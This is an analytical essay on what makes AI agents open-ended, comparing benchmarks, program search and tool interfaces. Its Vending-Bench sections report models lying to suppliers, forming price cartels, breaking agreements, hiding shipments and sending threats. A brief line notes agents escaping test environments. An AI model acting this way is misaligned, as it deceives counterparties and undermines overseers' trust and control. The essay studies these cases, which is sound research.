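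Claude Opus 4.8 did best in the benchmark's first results, published in June 2026, fully completing 20.6% of the tasks and earning 54.8% of the available credit when partial progress counted. Models have improved quickly since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% partial credit for that model and 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 on the subset of tasks that work without internet access. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), last updated on 3 September, lists 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1. That figure may not be comparable, because OpenAI notes that Anthropic's own evaluation of the model used modified tasks and grading. Partial credit also makes agents look closer to finishing these tasks than they are, as the two scores for Opus 4.8 show.

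On this newer test, screen-only runs are harder to separate from runs with code. According to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which gives agents an additional shell, the main official runs typically rely on screen actions alone. But an agent with a keyboard and mouse can open a terminal window and type into it. GPT-5.5 put 78% of its effort into code, files and programming interfaces, even though it observed the computer only through screenshots. Claude Opus 4.7 split its effort about equally between such methods and ordinary clicking. Across the models XLANG Lab analysed, terminal commands made up 24.7% of all actions, almost as large a share as mouse clicks.

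The terminal lets these models use different kinds of strategy for the same task. On at least one OSWorld 2.0 task, an agent could succeed either by working through the program's windows or by directly editing the data behind them. Before release, XLANG Lab ran leading models on the tasks, partly to find solutions that a task's designer had not anticipated. The designers also checked separately for solutions that would exploit files or browser storage to earn credit without doing what the user asked. They scored the computer's final state without requiring a particular route, so that different valid solutions would count.

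### Why the early agents failed

Karpathy, who worked on *World of Bits*, thinks that researchers tried to build such agents too early. In his October 2025 interview with Patel, he said that an agent pressing keys and clicking at random gets rewards too rarely to learn from them. The agents lacked good representations, the internal features a neural network uses to encode its input. Pretraining a language model supplies these, and developers can then train the model to use a computer.

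The AI researcher Shunyu Yao gives a similar account in a 2025 blog post, "The Second Half". He writes that OpenAI's early plan was to turn the digital world into an environment and solve it with reinforcement learning. He argues that the plan lacked priors, or prior knowledge, which language pretraining later supplied, and that these turned out to matter more than the learning algorithm or the environment. He adds that pretraining gave models better priors for conversation than for controlling computers, and that reasoning before acting helped them apply their knowledge to less familiar settings.

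Both explanations fit the t/q formula. If q is tiny, the agent almost never succeeds, so reinforcement learning has almost no successes to learn from. A better prior makes the first successes common enough for learning to begin. The explanations differ on what the prior has to contain. Yao includes general knowledge of the world, whereas Karpathy's "representations" could remain in the cognitive core he favours, with much of the factual knowledge removed.

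The historical comparison has several confounds, the first being that the tasks changed. The older results score agents relative to people on tiny web pages, while the newer ones report completion rates on a full desktop, so they are different measurements. This probably makes the contrast look smaller than it is, because the newer tasks are much harder. Even so, the best control would be an agent trained from scratch on OSWorld, and none of these results includes one.

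Modern systems also use far more computation. This does little for blind search, as the random typist example showed, but it could help a learning agent much more, especially one that received some reward early on. However, much of the additional computation went into pretraining, so the increases in computation and knowledge are partly the same change.

Better vision is another possible explanation. Humphreys and colleagues gave their agent a small image of the screen and a text description of the elements on the page. When they removed the description, performance fell by 75%. An agent that cannot read a form from its pixels will fail even if it knows how to fill it in. Some of the progress since then must come from models' ability to read a screen rather than from knowledge of how to reach a goal.

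Developers now train models specifically to use computers. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general model, completed 5.0% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, while OpenCUA-72B, a model of similar size specialised for operating computers, completed 45.0%. General pretraining was not enough for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, so we can't credit pretraining with the whole improvement. This is consistent with Karpathy's account, in which computer-use training comes after pretraining.

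There is strong evidence that a keyboard and mouse were not enough to make agents open-ended, and fairly strong evidence that agents also needed a large store of human knowledge. For a fixed set of tasks, demonstrations could supply that knowledge. The main argument for language pretraining in particular is that it covers a broader range of tasks. A pretrained model could attempt a task such as claiming travel expenses without anyone first recording thousands of people doing it.

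### Mutations from a language model

Program search allows a more controlled comparison, because a researcher can change the source of the mutations while keeping the programming language and the tests the same.

In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) tested mutations on a short function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two. They introduced up to five bugs. Four were misnamed variables, and the fifth changed the division by two to a division by three. They then measured how often a single mutation fixed all the bugs.

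One source of mutations was a standard random operator from genetic programming, which evolves code. The other was a language model with 300 million parameters, tiny by current standards, trained on programmers' changes to code on GitHub and their short descriptions of those changes. With random mutation, the success rate fell exponentially as the number of bugs increased, and none of 100,000 attempts repaired all five bugs. The language model could repair all five in one step. Its success rate dropped noticeably only with the fifth bug, which was a different type from the others.

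We would expect the exponential fall if random mutation has to get each repair right independently. If each repair had a 1 in 100 chance, all five together would have a 1 in 10¹⁰ chance. A model that recognises the mistake in one variable name is likely to correct the others too, so its repairs are not independent.

This test favours the language model in two ways. Misnamed variables are a common human mistake, so GitHub contains many similar repairs. The test also allowed only one mutation, whereas evolution can accumulate improvements over many generations if the score rewards them. The test shows how much knowledge can improve a single step, which matters most when the intermediate steps don't raise the score.

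In their main experiment, Lehman and colleagues used the same model to evolve Python programs that design simple walking robots out of masses and springs. Each run started from designs that could barely walk, tested about a million changes, and kept the best robot for each combination of height, width and mass. Most runs found a robot for nearly all of the 1,728 combinations, even though the model's training data contained no such programs. General knowledge of how people change code was therefore useful for a new kind of program.

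The interface affected how useful that knowledge was. In early tests, the programs built a robot by adding entries directly to a data structure. The model did better when Lehman and colleagues supplied commands for adding the parts, because these looked more like ordinary Python. Both versions could describe the same robots, but the commands made good programs more probable under the model's prior.

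*Language Model Crossover* (2023) instead varied the amount of knowledge, by testing three sizes of model on the same robot problem. The models came from one family and were all trained on code. In each run, the model received several existing programs and wrote a new one. The largest model, with six billion parameters, produced fitter and more varied robots than the smaller ones, and about 30% of its outputs were valid designs. Model size affects reasoning skill as well as knowledge, so this experiment cannot separate their effects.

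### What the model contributes to FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Later systems used the same approach on open problems in mathematics. In FunSearch (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*), a pretrained model takes two of the better programs found so far and writes a new version. Software runs the new program, scores it and adds it to the collection if it works.

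One problem, the cap set problem, is to choose as many points as possible from an n-dimensional grid, with three possible values for each coordinate, without any three lying on a line. In eight dimensions there are roughly 3¹⁶⁰⁰ possibilities to search. Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote a program that adds points one at a time, always taking the permitted point with the highest priority. The language model wrote only the function that assigns the priorities, so FunSearch searched for functions rather than searching the sets of points directly. Starting from a function that gave every point the same priority, it found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known. Only 4 of 140 runs found it. A typical experiment used about a million samples from the model.

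The model may have needed little mathematical knowledge. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think it made little use of the problem's context and mainly supplied varied, valid programs with an occasional interesting idea. Their results did not depend much on which language model they used, as long as it had trained on enough code. If they are right, the most useful knowledge was about how programs work. Random mutation lacks that knowledge, so researchers who use it usually have to design the mutations for each problem by hand.

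People supplied the rest, often by narrowing the search. Holding most of the program fixed improved the results, because the model could no longer waste attempts on parts that were already right. FunSearch also worked on a related problem whose solutions set a lower limit on how fast cap sets grow with the number of dimensions. It first raised this limit from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the winning program and noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates symmetrically. When they restricted the search to sets with that symmetry, the limit rose to 2.2202.

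AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, can change much larger pieces of code. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a similar loop, in which a language model alters some of the better programs and an evaluator, usually written by the user, scores the new versions. In the original AlphaEvolve paper, Novikov and colleagues (2025) removed parts of the system one at a time. Results got worse when they used only a small model, left out information about the problem, or stopped feeding earlier programs back into the search. Knowledge and search both contributed, and a stronger model helped more than it had in FunSearch.

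Human knowledge also enters through the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would guide it towards valid solutions. The courier example has the same difficulty. A pretrained model reduces the need for a detailed score, but the search still needs a way to recognise progress.

### Simple sampling against evolution

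If a pretrained model already proposes good programs, elaborate evolution may add little. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods. One sampled many independent programs from a language model and kept the best. The other generated programs in batches and showed the model earlier programs that had run successfully, chosen at random regardless of score.

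The comparison used nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, with a budget of $20 per problem for each method. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sampling in batches did so on six. The batch method also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four, probably with a smaller budget.

In AutoML-Zero, by contrast, evolution was far better than random search on difficult tasks. Random sampling from a pretrained model differs because most of the useful selection has already happened in training. But all the methods that Gideoni and colleagues compared used pretrained models, so their experiment measures the value of the search procedure, not that of pretraining.

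A good search procedure can probably still help, but it makes far less difference than replacing blind search with a useful prior. On one problem, which asks how many spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve reached 593, while both simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. AlphaEvolve's larger budget and additional expert knowledge may explain the gap. *CodeEvolve* (2025) also reports that its evolutionary system beat ShinkaEvolve and another system on six of nine problems under matched conditions.

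Two other factors made a larger difference in the experiments of Gideoni and colleagues. The first was knowledge in the prompt. ShinkaEvolve's standard instructions for packing circles into a square include expert hints, such as placing circles of different sizes at the corners and edges. It found the best-known result in all three runs with those hints, but in only one of three with minimal instructions. The model, the search and the starting program were the same, though the sample is small.

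The second was the space of possible solutions. On the uncertainty inequality problem, where lower numbers are better, AlphaEvolve and all three other methods had improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions and was easier to optimise. All three methods they ran then reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as the first.

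This result is some evidence that open-endedness comes from the interface, since a wider space allowed every method to do better while the models' knowledge stayed the same. But the new formulation also made the search easier, and people with mathematical knowledge had to choose it because the search systems could not make that change themselves. Gideoni and colleagues therefore call present systems a confined form of open-ended search. Although the programming language is Turing-complete and so permits any computation, the evaluator fixes which results count.

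### Choosing among endless possibilities

Some researchers want AI systems to create problems as well as solve them. *OMNI* (2023) points out that an environment with endless possible tasks needs a way to choose which to learn next. Difficulty alone is a poor guide, because a robot could forever practise kicking a ball into a goal from slightly different positions. It could learn each version, but the later ones would teach it almost nothing.

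In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) use a language model to write new training environments for a simulated robot in Python. They argue that because Python is Turing-complete, such a system could in principle create any environment that a computer can simulate. They also recognise that the search may be intractable, since most possible environments are trivial, repetitive or too hard. They therefore guide it with the language model's knowledge of what people find interesting, learned from human writing.

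The system works in a cycle:

1. A language model reads descriptions of earlier tasks, including failures, and proposes a new one that should be interesting and possible to learn.
2. A language model writes the code for the environment and the reward.
3. A further check compares the task with similar earlier ones and discards it if it adds nothing interesting.
4. The robot trains on the task, and a program tests whether it has succeeded.
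5. The system stores the result and uses it when proposing later tasks.

In one run with training, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the system rejected one more as uninteresting. After the robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the system proposed a bridge with both. When an obstacle course was too hard, the system produced one with fewer obstacles.

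When Faldor and colleagues removed interestingness from the instructions and skipped the later check for it, the tasks became significantly less varied. Variety also fell when the system had no record of earlier tasks. These results support the claim that an unlimited space of programs needs guidance, part of which comes from memory of past attempts.

The comparison probably understates the contribution of pretraining. Even without the request for interesting tasks, a language model wrote every environment, and it would favour tasks that make sense to people. A control that generated random Python programs would have tested the value of the model's knowledge more directly. One measure of progress is also somewhat circular, because it relies on a language model to judge which tasks are interesting. The measure of variety is more independent, because it compares descriptions and code and doesn't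 depend on whether they are interesting.

The environments were also much narrower than Python allows. Faldor and colleagues limited the system to one physics simulator for practical reasons, and the robot had only six actions: moving forward, moving backward, turning left, turning right, jumping and doing nothing. The language model could invent new bridges, buttons and moving platforms, but the robot's actions stayed the same.

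## Language models confined to a fixed list of tools

Many language models are limited in much the same way as the robot in OMNI-EPIC, because developers give them a fixed list of tools. Whether a knowledgeable model's strategies stay open-ended depends on what input the tools accept and on who or what receives that input. If knowledge were enough, its strategies would stay open-ended even if it could act only through a panel of ten buttons.

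### Three kinds of tool list

The simplest lists contain complete options, such as "refund the customer", and the model only has to pick one. Other lists contain tools that take structured arguments, which are values of a fixed type, such as amounts and dates. A refund tool might accept any sum up to $500. Some lists include a tool with a free-text field, whose contents go to a person, another model, or an interpreter that runs them as code.

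A fixed list of tools gives a language model a closed set of actions if each item on the list is a complete action. The set is usually still closed if the tools take structured arguments, such as amounts and dates, because someone could write out every permitted value. It is no longer closed if any tool accepts free text, however few other tools are on the list.

Suppose an online shop gives its model five tools, which let it look up an order, check the calendar, refund an amount, put an order on hold until a given date, and send a message to any email address. A user asks the model to get a signed form to an office in another city by Friday. The first four tools can't deliver the form. But with the message tool, the model can write to a courier, ask the office whether it accepts scans, look for a colleague travelling that way, or ask an administrator for a browser. Without that tool, it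 couldn't use any of these strategies.

As with the email account considered earlier, this depends on the people who read the messages. If the shop's software answered every message with the same automatic reply, the model could still write any message, but doing so would not help it deliver the form.

The test environment CrucibleBench combines a fixed list of commands with free text. Its paper, *Old Worlds for New Agents*, describes a text world with 12 rooms, 14 items and seven types of command, and counts its "enumerable action space" as an advantage because invalid actions are easy to detect. However, one of the commands, "talk", accepts any sentence the model writes. In one run, GPT-5.4 found a signet ring, asked a captain whether it was his, returned it, and then asked for his recommendation to join the town watch. He agreed on turn 14 of 50. Nobody could have listed those sentences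 beforehand, but the command is only partly open because its main effect is to make the captain more or less trusting.

No general procedure can work out what every set of commands permits, and designers can misjudge what their own lists permit. For example, in 2026, AI developers disclosed that agents had left test environments meant to confine them.

### Choosing among written options

Games provide the best evidence on complete options because very different agents can play the same game. In 2023, Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes. The player reads a scene and picks from several written choices. Labels on the choices record points and conduct such as deception, theft and killing, so researchers can count what each agent does.

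*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several agents on ten of these games. One chose at random. Another, a reinforcement learner, had trained for hours on each game to earn as many points as possible. A language model, Llama 2 7B, had not trained on the games and received only the scene, the choices and a list of achievements to aim for. An "oracle" agent used the labels to avoid unethical choices.

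| Agent | Average points | Killings (random choice = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 11.98 | 100 |
| Llama 2 7B | 12.84 | 81 |
| Llama 2 7B with an ethical instruction | 12.39 | 77 |
| Reinforcement learner | 29.67 | 162 |
| Oracle | 13.1 | 30 |

The reinforcement learner chose to kill more than five times as often as the oracle. Every agent had the same choices in the same scenes, so these differences came entirely from which choices they picked. An agent's knowledge from pretraining, practice or the labels strongly affected its conduct, but could not give it new choices. A model that thinks of bribing a guard can do so only if the scene includes that choice.

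The scores are a poor guide to the value of pretraining. Mujtaba and colleagues used Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, instead of GPT-4, which Pan and colleagues had used, so that others could reproduce the results. The reinforcement learner also relied on pretraining, because it used a pretrained language model to encode the text. The learner's higher score probably reflects its practice on the games.

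Practice produced similar results in a newer game, Slay the Spire. The player fights through a tower using a deck of cards, and each decision is a choice among the cards, targets, routes and rewards on offer. *Amber Eye*, by the pseudonymous programmer 8e9f, describes an engine that started with almost no knowledge of how the game works and played about 13.8 million games against the simulator in a month on a desktop computer. It then won 90 out of 100 games with one character at the hardest level, examining up to 262,000 positions per move.

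In six months, the best language models went from struggling to beat the same game to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that they win at most 20% at the hardest setting. The two tests may differ in characters, rules and time per move, so these figures are only roughly comparable. Still, a system with no knowledge of anything outside the game can evidently play it extremely well.

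A fixed list of actions probably leaves little room for general knowledge to matter. Knowledge of couriers, email and human psychology gives a player no extra moves in Slay the Spire, though it can reduce the practice a player needs, which is valuable when a system can't play 13.8 million games. A fixed list still leaves room for novelty, as shown by AlphaGo's move 37 and by Amber Eye, which developed a style that 8e9f had not seen in other players. Both systems found new ways of combining moves that somebody else had defined.

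Software can also limit an agent that types commands to choosing from a list. *From Masks to Worlds* (2025) distinguishes choice-based games from parser-based ones, in which the player types commands such as "open door". The experiments in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used parser-based games, but the prompt listed reference actions, warned that anything else would fail, and instructed the model not to create its own. This spares the agent from searching through useless text, as does the word selection that Shi and colleagues used for flight bookings.

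A fixed list of commands may restrict a model less than it seems to. A text game's parser accepts only the commands its author programmed, so a player can type far more than the game can carry out. If a model already knows the right commands, the list mainly saves it some failed attempts.

### Prices and other structured arguments

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a simulated business, is a useful test because its tools include all three kinds. A language model starts with $500 and a vending machine, for which it pays a fee of $2 a day. It buys stock from wholesalers, fills the machine, sets prices and collects the takings. It must do the physical work through a sub-agent, a second AI agent that stands in for a person or robot at the machine.

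| What the tool accepts | Tools in the original Vending-Bench |
|---|---|
| No content | Check the money balance; see what is in storage; wait for the next day |
| Structured values | Stock the machine; set prices (both through the sub-agent) |
| Free text | Send an email; search the web; instruct or question the sub-agent; write notes |

Price setting alone allows an enormous number of actions. The machine has 12 slots, and if each price can be anything from one cent to $10, there are 1,000¹², or 10³⁶, possible price lists. They all have the same kind of effect, changing how much of each product people buy. The simulation calculates these sales from a reference price, a normal level of sales and a measure of how strongly customers react to price, and then adjusts for the day, the season and the weather.

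Within that range, a model's judgement matters a great deal. GPT-4o mini sold an average of 473 items, more than the 344 sold by a human participant, but finished with $582 against the human's $844 because its prices were too low. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept track of daily sales and worked out that they rose at weekends, which the human never noticed. Both models had the same price-setting tool. Better prices brought in more money, but a model could not use them to find a new supplier or persuade an existing one to charge less.

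Structured arguments keep a list of tools closed unless someone looks for a message in the values. An agent that can only make payments could send someone 8 cents, then 5, 12 and 16, which spell "help" if the recipient reads the amounts as positions in the alphabet. The customers in Vending-Bench are simulated by a formula, so they don't look for messages. In a real market, competitors watch one another's prices, so even a numeric field can carry some information to people who interpret it.

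### What the email tool adds

In Vending-Bench, a model must use email to order the products it sells. It searches for wholesalers and writes to them about their products, then sends an email that specifies the items, quantities, delivery address and an account number to charge. Another language model, GPT-4o, writes the wholesalers' replies, using information about the real companies from the web.

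An agent typing at random would almost never produce an order that a wholesaler could read. Pretraining gives a model knowledge of what a wholesaler is and what a business email looks like, and the email field lets the model use that knowledge in a way that a list of complete options would not.

In the original results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218, including unsold stock, and o3-mini with $907. The one human participant, who played for five hours, reached $844. GPT-4o averaged $335, less than the starting balance. Among the four strongest models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro used email least and made the least money, as we would expect if ordering by email is the only way to get stock.

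Email also gave failing models many more ways to act on their mistakes. In its shortest run, Sonnet treated an order as delivered while it was still on the way. It wrote to a company's executives about a "critical system failure", announced that the business was closing, and then reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a financial crime. After wrongly concluding that a supplier had not delivered, Claude 3.5 Haiku sent increasingly extreme legal threats and eventually demanded $30,926.50 with one second's notice.

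Nobody listed these responses in advance, and an interface with only ten buttons would have prevented all of them. But the simulation generated replies only from wholesalers, so an email to the FBI could only use up the model's time. Similarly, the model can send the sub-agent any instructions through a free-text field, but the sub-agent can only stock the machine, set prices, collect cash and check the inventory. In both cases, the effect of the model's text depends on what the recipient can do with it.

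### Strategies in the later vending tests

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* made the simulation less predictable. Suppliers may overcharge or change the terms of a deal, deliveries can be late, reliable suppliers can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. The simulation now runs for a year, and the score is the final bank balance. Andon Labs, where Backlund and Petersson work, also created an arena in which several models run competing machines at one location and may trade or cooperate.

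Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports average balances of $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra, $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $11,182 for Claude Opus 5 and $35 for the older Grok 4.3. According to Andon Labs, the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate throughout the year and find good prices, either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers. Models need the search and email tools to find suppliers and bargain with them. The scores measure money, though, and a model could earn a lot by repeating one good strategy.

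The emails are better evidence of variety. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier had refused its request for a price of $1.00. The model then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. By that standard, Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers.

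In the arena, models can email rivals as well as suppliers. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest in which the models could email one another under pseudonyms and soon began coordinating prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its arena games. Earlier in the year, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel, sent competitors to expensive suppliers, and sold chocolate bars at a markup to rivals that urgently needed stock. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes Claude Fable 5's plan to make a competitor dependent on it by supplying it.

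These strategies did not all go through the email tool.

| Strategy | Model | What carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing a rival supplier's price | Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7, GPT-6 Sol | Email |
| Forming a price cartel | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 5 | Email to agree; price setting to comply |
| Selling below an agreed minimum | GPT-5.6 Sol | Price setting |
| Sending rivals to expensive suppliers | Claude Opus 4.6 | Email |
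| Making a rival dependent on its supplies (planned) | Claude Fable 5 | Email to arrange sales |
| Keeping goods it was never charged for | GPT-6 Sol | Not correcting the supplier's mistake |
| Hiding duplicate shipments | Grok 4.7 | A rule in its own notes, followed by silence |

Most strategies that need somebody else's agreement or belief depend on email. An email can also change what it means to use another tool. Cutting a price is an ordinary use of the price tool, but GPT-5.6 Sol broke an agreement by doing so after promising by email not to. A designer who examined the tools separately could easily miss this interaction.

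The strategies were partly predictable. Andon Labs had allowed models to cooperate in the arena and told them that only their bank balance counted. People have long formed cartels and bluffed suppliers, so a pretrained model would know about both. But neither strategy needed its own tool. The models needed only an email field and a recipient that responded to arguments and offers.

Models given the same tools also behaved very differently, so, as in MACHIAVELLI, a model's inclinations are separate from what it could do. Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it. GPT-6 Astra earned the highest average balance and, according to Andon Labs, never lied. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that Claude Opus 4.8 still fixed prices sometimes but no longer made false refund promises or used supplies as leverage, as earlier Claude models had.

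Detailed knowledge didn't always help. A Chinese news item, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th even though it recalled from the Vending-Bench paper that every product had a reference price, a base level of sales and a price sensitivity. It also suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were part of a test, which was partly correct. But it placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly. This may be an example of Karpathy's worry that knowledge can mislead a model, although nobody has shown that its suspicions caused its poor result.

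Vending-Bench does not isolate email's contribution to the variety of model behavior. A control would replace the email field with an order form that accepted only product names and quantities, and change nothing else. Models could still buy stock but couldn't bluff, threaten or form cartels by message. The table above suggests that most of the variety would disappear, though some models might find ways to signal through prices.

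### When people read the messages

In a simulation, the email tool can affect only what the designers and the supplier model allow. Anthropic gave a similar tool to Claude Sonnet 3.7 when the model ran a small shop in the company's office. The model could search the web, email wholesalers, and ask for physical help by email. Employees of Andon Labs then came to the office and restocked the shelves.

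The model had no arm, but it did not need a tool called "restock" because a person could read its request and carry it out. In principle, the model could use the same field to ask for any other job that a person was willing to do, such as posting a signed form. A simulated wholesaler probably could not post the form, however well it understood the message.

Andon Labs has since tried a much wider interface in *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where models think up their own businesses and run them in the real world. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) lists their tools as a bank account, a debit card, online payments, web hosting, a browser, email and the ability to create sub-agents. The three models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece.

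The businesses included a translation service and a same-day funeral programme service, which a model limited to running a vending machine could not start. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average loss, $89, but sold nothing. The wider interface let the models try more kinds of business but made none of them profitable, so an agent can have open-ended strategies and still choose badly among them. However, 77 hours is a short time to establish a real company.

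### Proofs without tools

A model with an empty tool list can only produce text, so anything it achieves depends on the value of the text itself or on what readers do with it. Mathematics is a clear example. In July 2025, OpenAI reported that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, scoring 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The model worked under the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical language. Google DeepMind reported the same score for a version of its Gemini model that also worked in natural language.

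The absence of tools matters because the results of a system with tools don't show what knowledge and reasoning can do by themselves. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve also produced new mathematics, but they did so by running and scoring programs. In Liu's example from mathematical research, the model searched the literature.

A model without tools can still search by writing down an attempt, finding an error and trying something else before answering. Its own text serves as working memory. In the search formula, the model supplies its own feedback, so it doesn't have to guess a whole proof at once. This works only as far as the model can recognise its mistakes.

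Competition problems are weak evidence of open-endedness even in this purely intellectual sense because, as Liu points out, they have a fixed syllabus and a guaranteed solution. A model that can solve them has a large stock of methods and can combine those methods in ways that nobody specified, which is more than a chess engine can do outside chess. Research mathematics would be a stronger test, provided the developers documented that the model had no tools.

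The range of ideas a proof can contain is different from the range of effects it can have. Olympiad graders give each solution a whole number of points from 0 to 7, so six problems allow only 8⁶, or 262,144, different score sheets, which is 18 bits. If the graders only write down the scores, a contestant's proofs can't have a greater variety of effects than that, however original they are. A program that only accepts or rejects a proof allows one bit.

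The effects are much less limited if people can act on what they read. Suppose somebody asks a chatbot with no tools how to get a form to another city by Friday, then books the courier it recommends. The chatbot's text reached a person who could act on it, much as the shopkeeping model's emails reached people who could fill a shelf. Text output therefore confines a model to a fixed set of effects only if something restricts what readers will do with it. That is why Arbital's notes treat restricting an AI that only answers questions as a research problem, even though such an AI has no tools.

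The ten-button model can think of many ways to deliver the form but can carry out none of them, so its ideas can be open-ended even though its effects are not. Someone who believes that open-endedness comes from knowledge could reply that these plans show an ability the model already has, since connecting it to an email account would let it carry out some of them without further training. The account would not help the evolving population of programs until those programs could write a sensible message.

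This is a good argument that ideas matter, but it overstates the value of ideas about the outside world. A plan may depend on whether a courier collects on Thursdays or whether the office accepts scans, and a model that can't ask may be wrong about either. Sonnet's report to the FBI was an original plan, but it rested on a mistake about a delivery that checking the inventory again later would have corrected. A model that can't check its assumptions can produce endless plans but can't find out which ones would work.

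Proofs avoid this problem because they contain everything needed to judge them. They are an unusually favourable case for knowledge without tools, just as self-copying was an unusually favourable target for search without knowledge. A model can reach a goal that is itself text, such as a proof, by writing it, but to get the signed form it needs a person or another system to act on what it writes.

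## The same model with a narrow and with an open interface

Giving a model more ways to act should let it do more. Several experiments keep the model fixed and change its action interface to measure how much more it can do.

A wider interface can help by enlarging the reachable set, which is the set of outcomes that some sequence of permitted actions would produce. Giving the ten-button model an email account would do this. A wider interface can also let the model reach the same outcomes in less time or with fewer actions, as a single button would if it combined the functions of two existing ones.

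When the same model succeeds more often with an open interface than with a narrow one, the improvement could come from either the interface or the model's knowledge. Nearly all experiments that make this comparison also use tasks with a known correct result, so a model that could find five ways to succeed scores the same as a model that can find only one. These experiments are therefore better evidence of how well models use an interface than of how varied their strategies become.

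### Programs in place of single calls

In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested CodeAct, a system in which a language model acts by writing short Python programs. They gave 17 models 82 tasks in areas such as travel planning, finance and web browsing, with hand-made tools for each area. Each model had up to ten turns per task to submit an answer that exactly matched the correct one.

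The models called the same tools in three ways. In the JSON condition, each model wrote a structured object that named one tool and supplied its arguments. In the text condition, it wrote the same request as a line of text in a fixed format. In the code condition, it wrote Python, so a single action could combine several calls.

| Model | JSON | Text | Code | Gain from code over JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
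| GPT-4 (1106) | 52.4% | 53.7% | 74.4% | +22.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (0613) | 26.8% | 20.7% | 51.2% | +24.4 |
| Claude Instant 1 | 31.7% | 24.4% | 20.7% | −11.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.7% | 3.7% | 11.0% | +7.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

If the model and the interface contributed separately, changing from JSON to code would add about the same amount for every model. For GPT-4 (1106) and Llama-2-13B, the interaction between model and interface is

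(74.4 − 52.4) − (0 − 0) = 22.0 percentage points.

This is 18 of the 82 tasks. In the same figures, replacing Llama-2-13B with GPT-4 added 52.4 points when both models used JSON and 74.4 points when both wrote code, so the effect of each factor depended on the other.

Llama-2-13B scored zero throughout, which weakens the calculation because a small benefit from writing code would not show up if the model still failed every task. The benefit also doesn't rise steadily with stronger models. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained slightly more than GPT-4, and Claude Instant did worse with code than with JSON. Code gave the best result for 12 of the 17 models.

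Wang and colleagues also ran a simpler test in which each task needed only one tool call, so loops and combinations couldn't help. Llama-2-13B got 38.1% of these calls right in Python and 37.3% in text, but only 8.5% in JSON. Using code instead of JSON made far less difference to the stronger model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored between 73.4% and 74.4% in all three formats. Wang and colleagues suggest that models know Python from pretraining, whereas companies may have trained their commercial models specifically to write JSON. Llama-2-13B could use its familiarity with Python to write single calls, but it couldn't plan a series of them.

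Most of GPT-4's gain probably came from needing fewer turns. Suppose an agent must compare prices from 12 couriers using a tool that returns one courier's price at a time. With JSON, it makes 12 calls and then answers, which takes 13 turns and exceeds the limit of ten. With Python, it can make all 12 calls in one turn with a loop and answer in the next. Code therefore lets the agent reach more outcomes within ten turns, but a JSON agent with 13 turns could do the same comparison. GPT-4 averaged 5.5 turns with code and 7.6 with JSON, so some of its JSON runs may have failed because they ran out of turns.

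Python also lets an agent import existing software packages, which does more than save steps. But each task came with tools made for its area, so probably few tasks depended on imported packages.

### An agent that writes and keeps its own actions

An open interface makes more difference when the supplied tools are missing something. *DynaSaur* (Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that fills such gaps itself. At each step, the model writes Python code that can use the internet and the operating system. If the code defines a new function, the harness saves it with a one-line description. The agent can later search these descriptions and retrieve up to ten of the most relevant functions.

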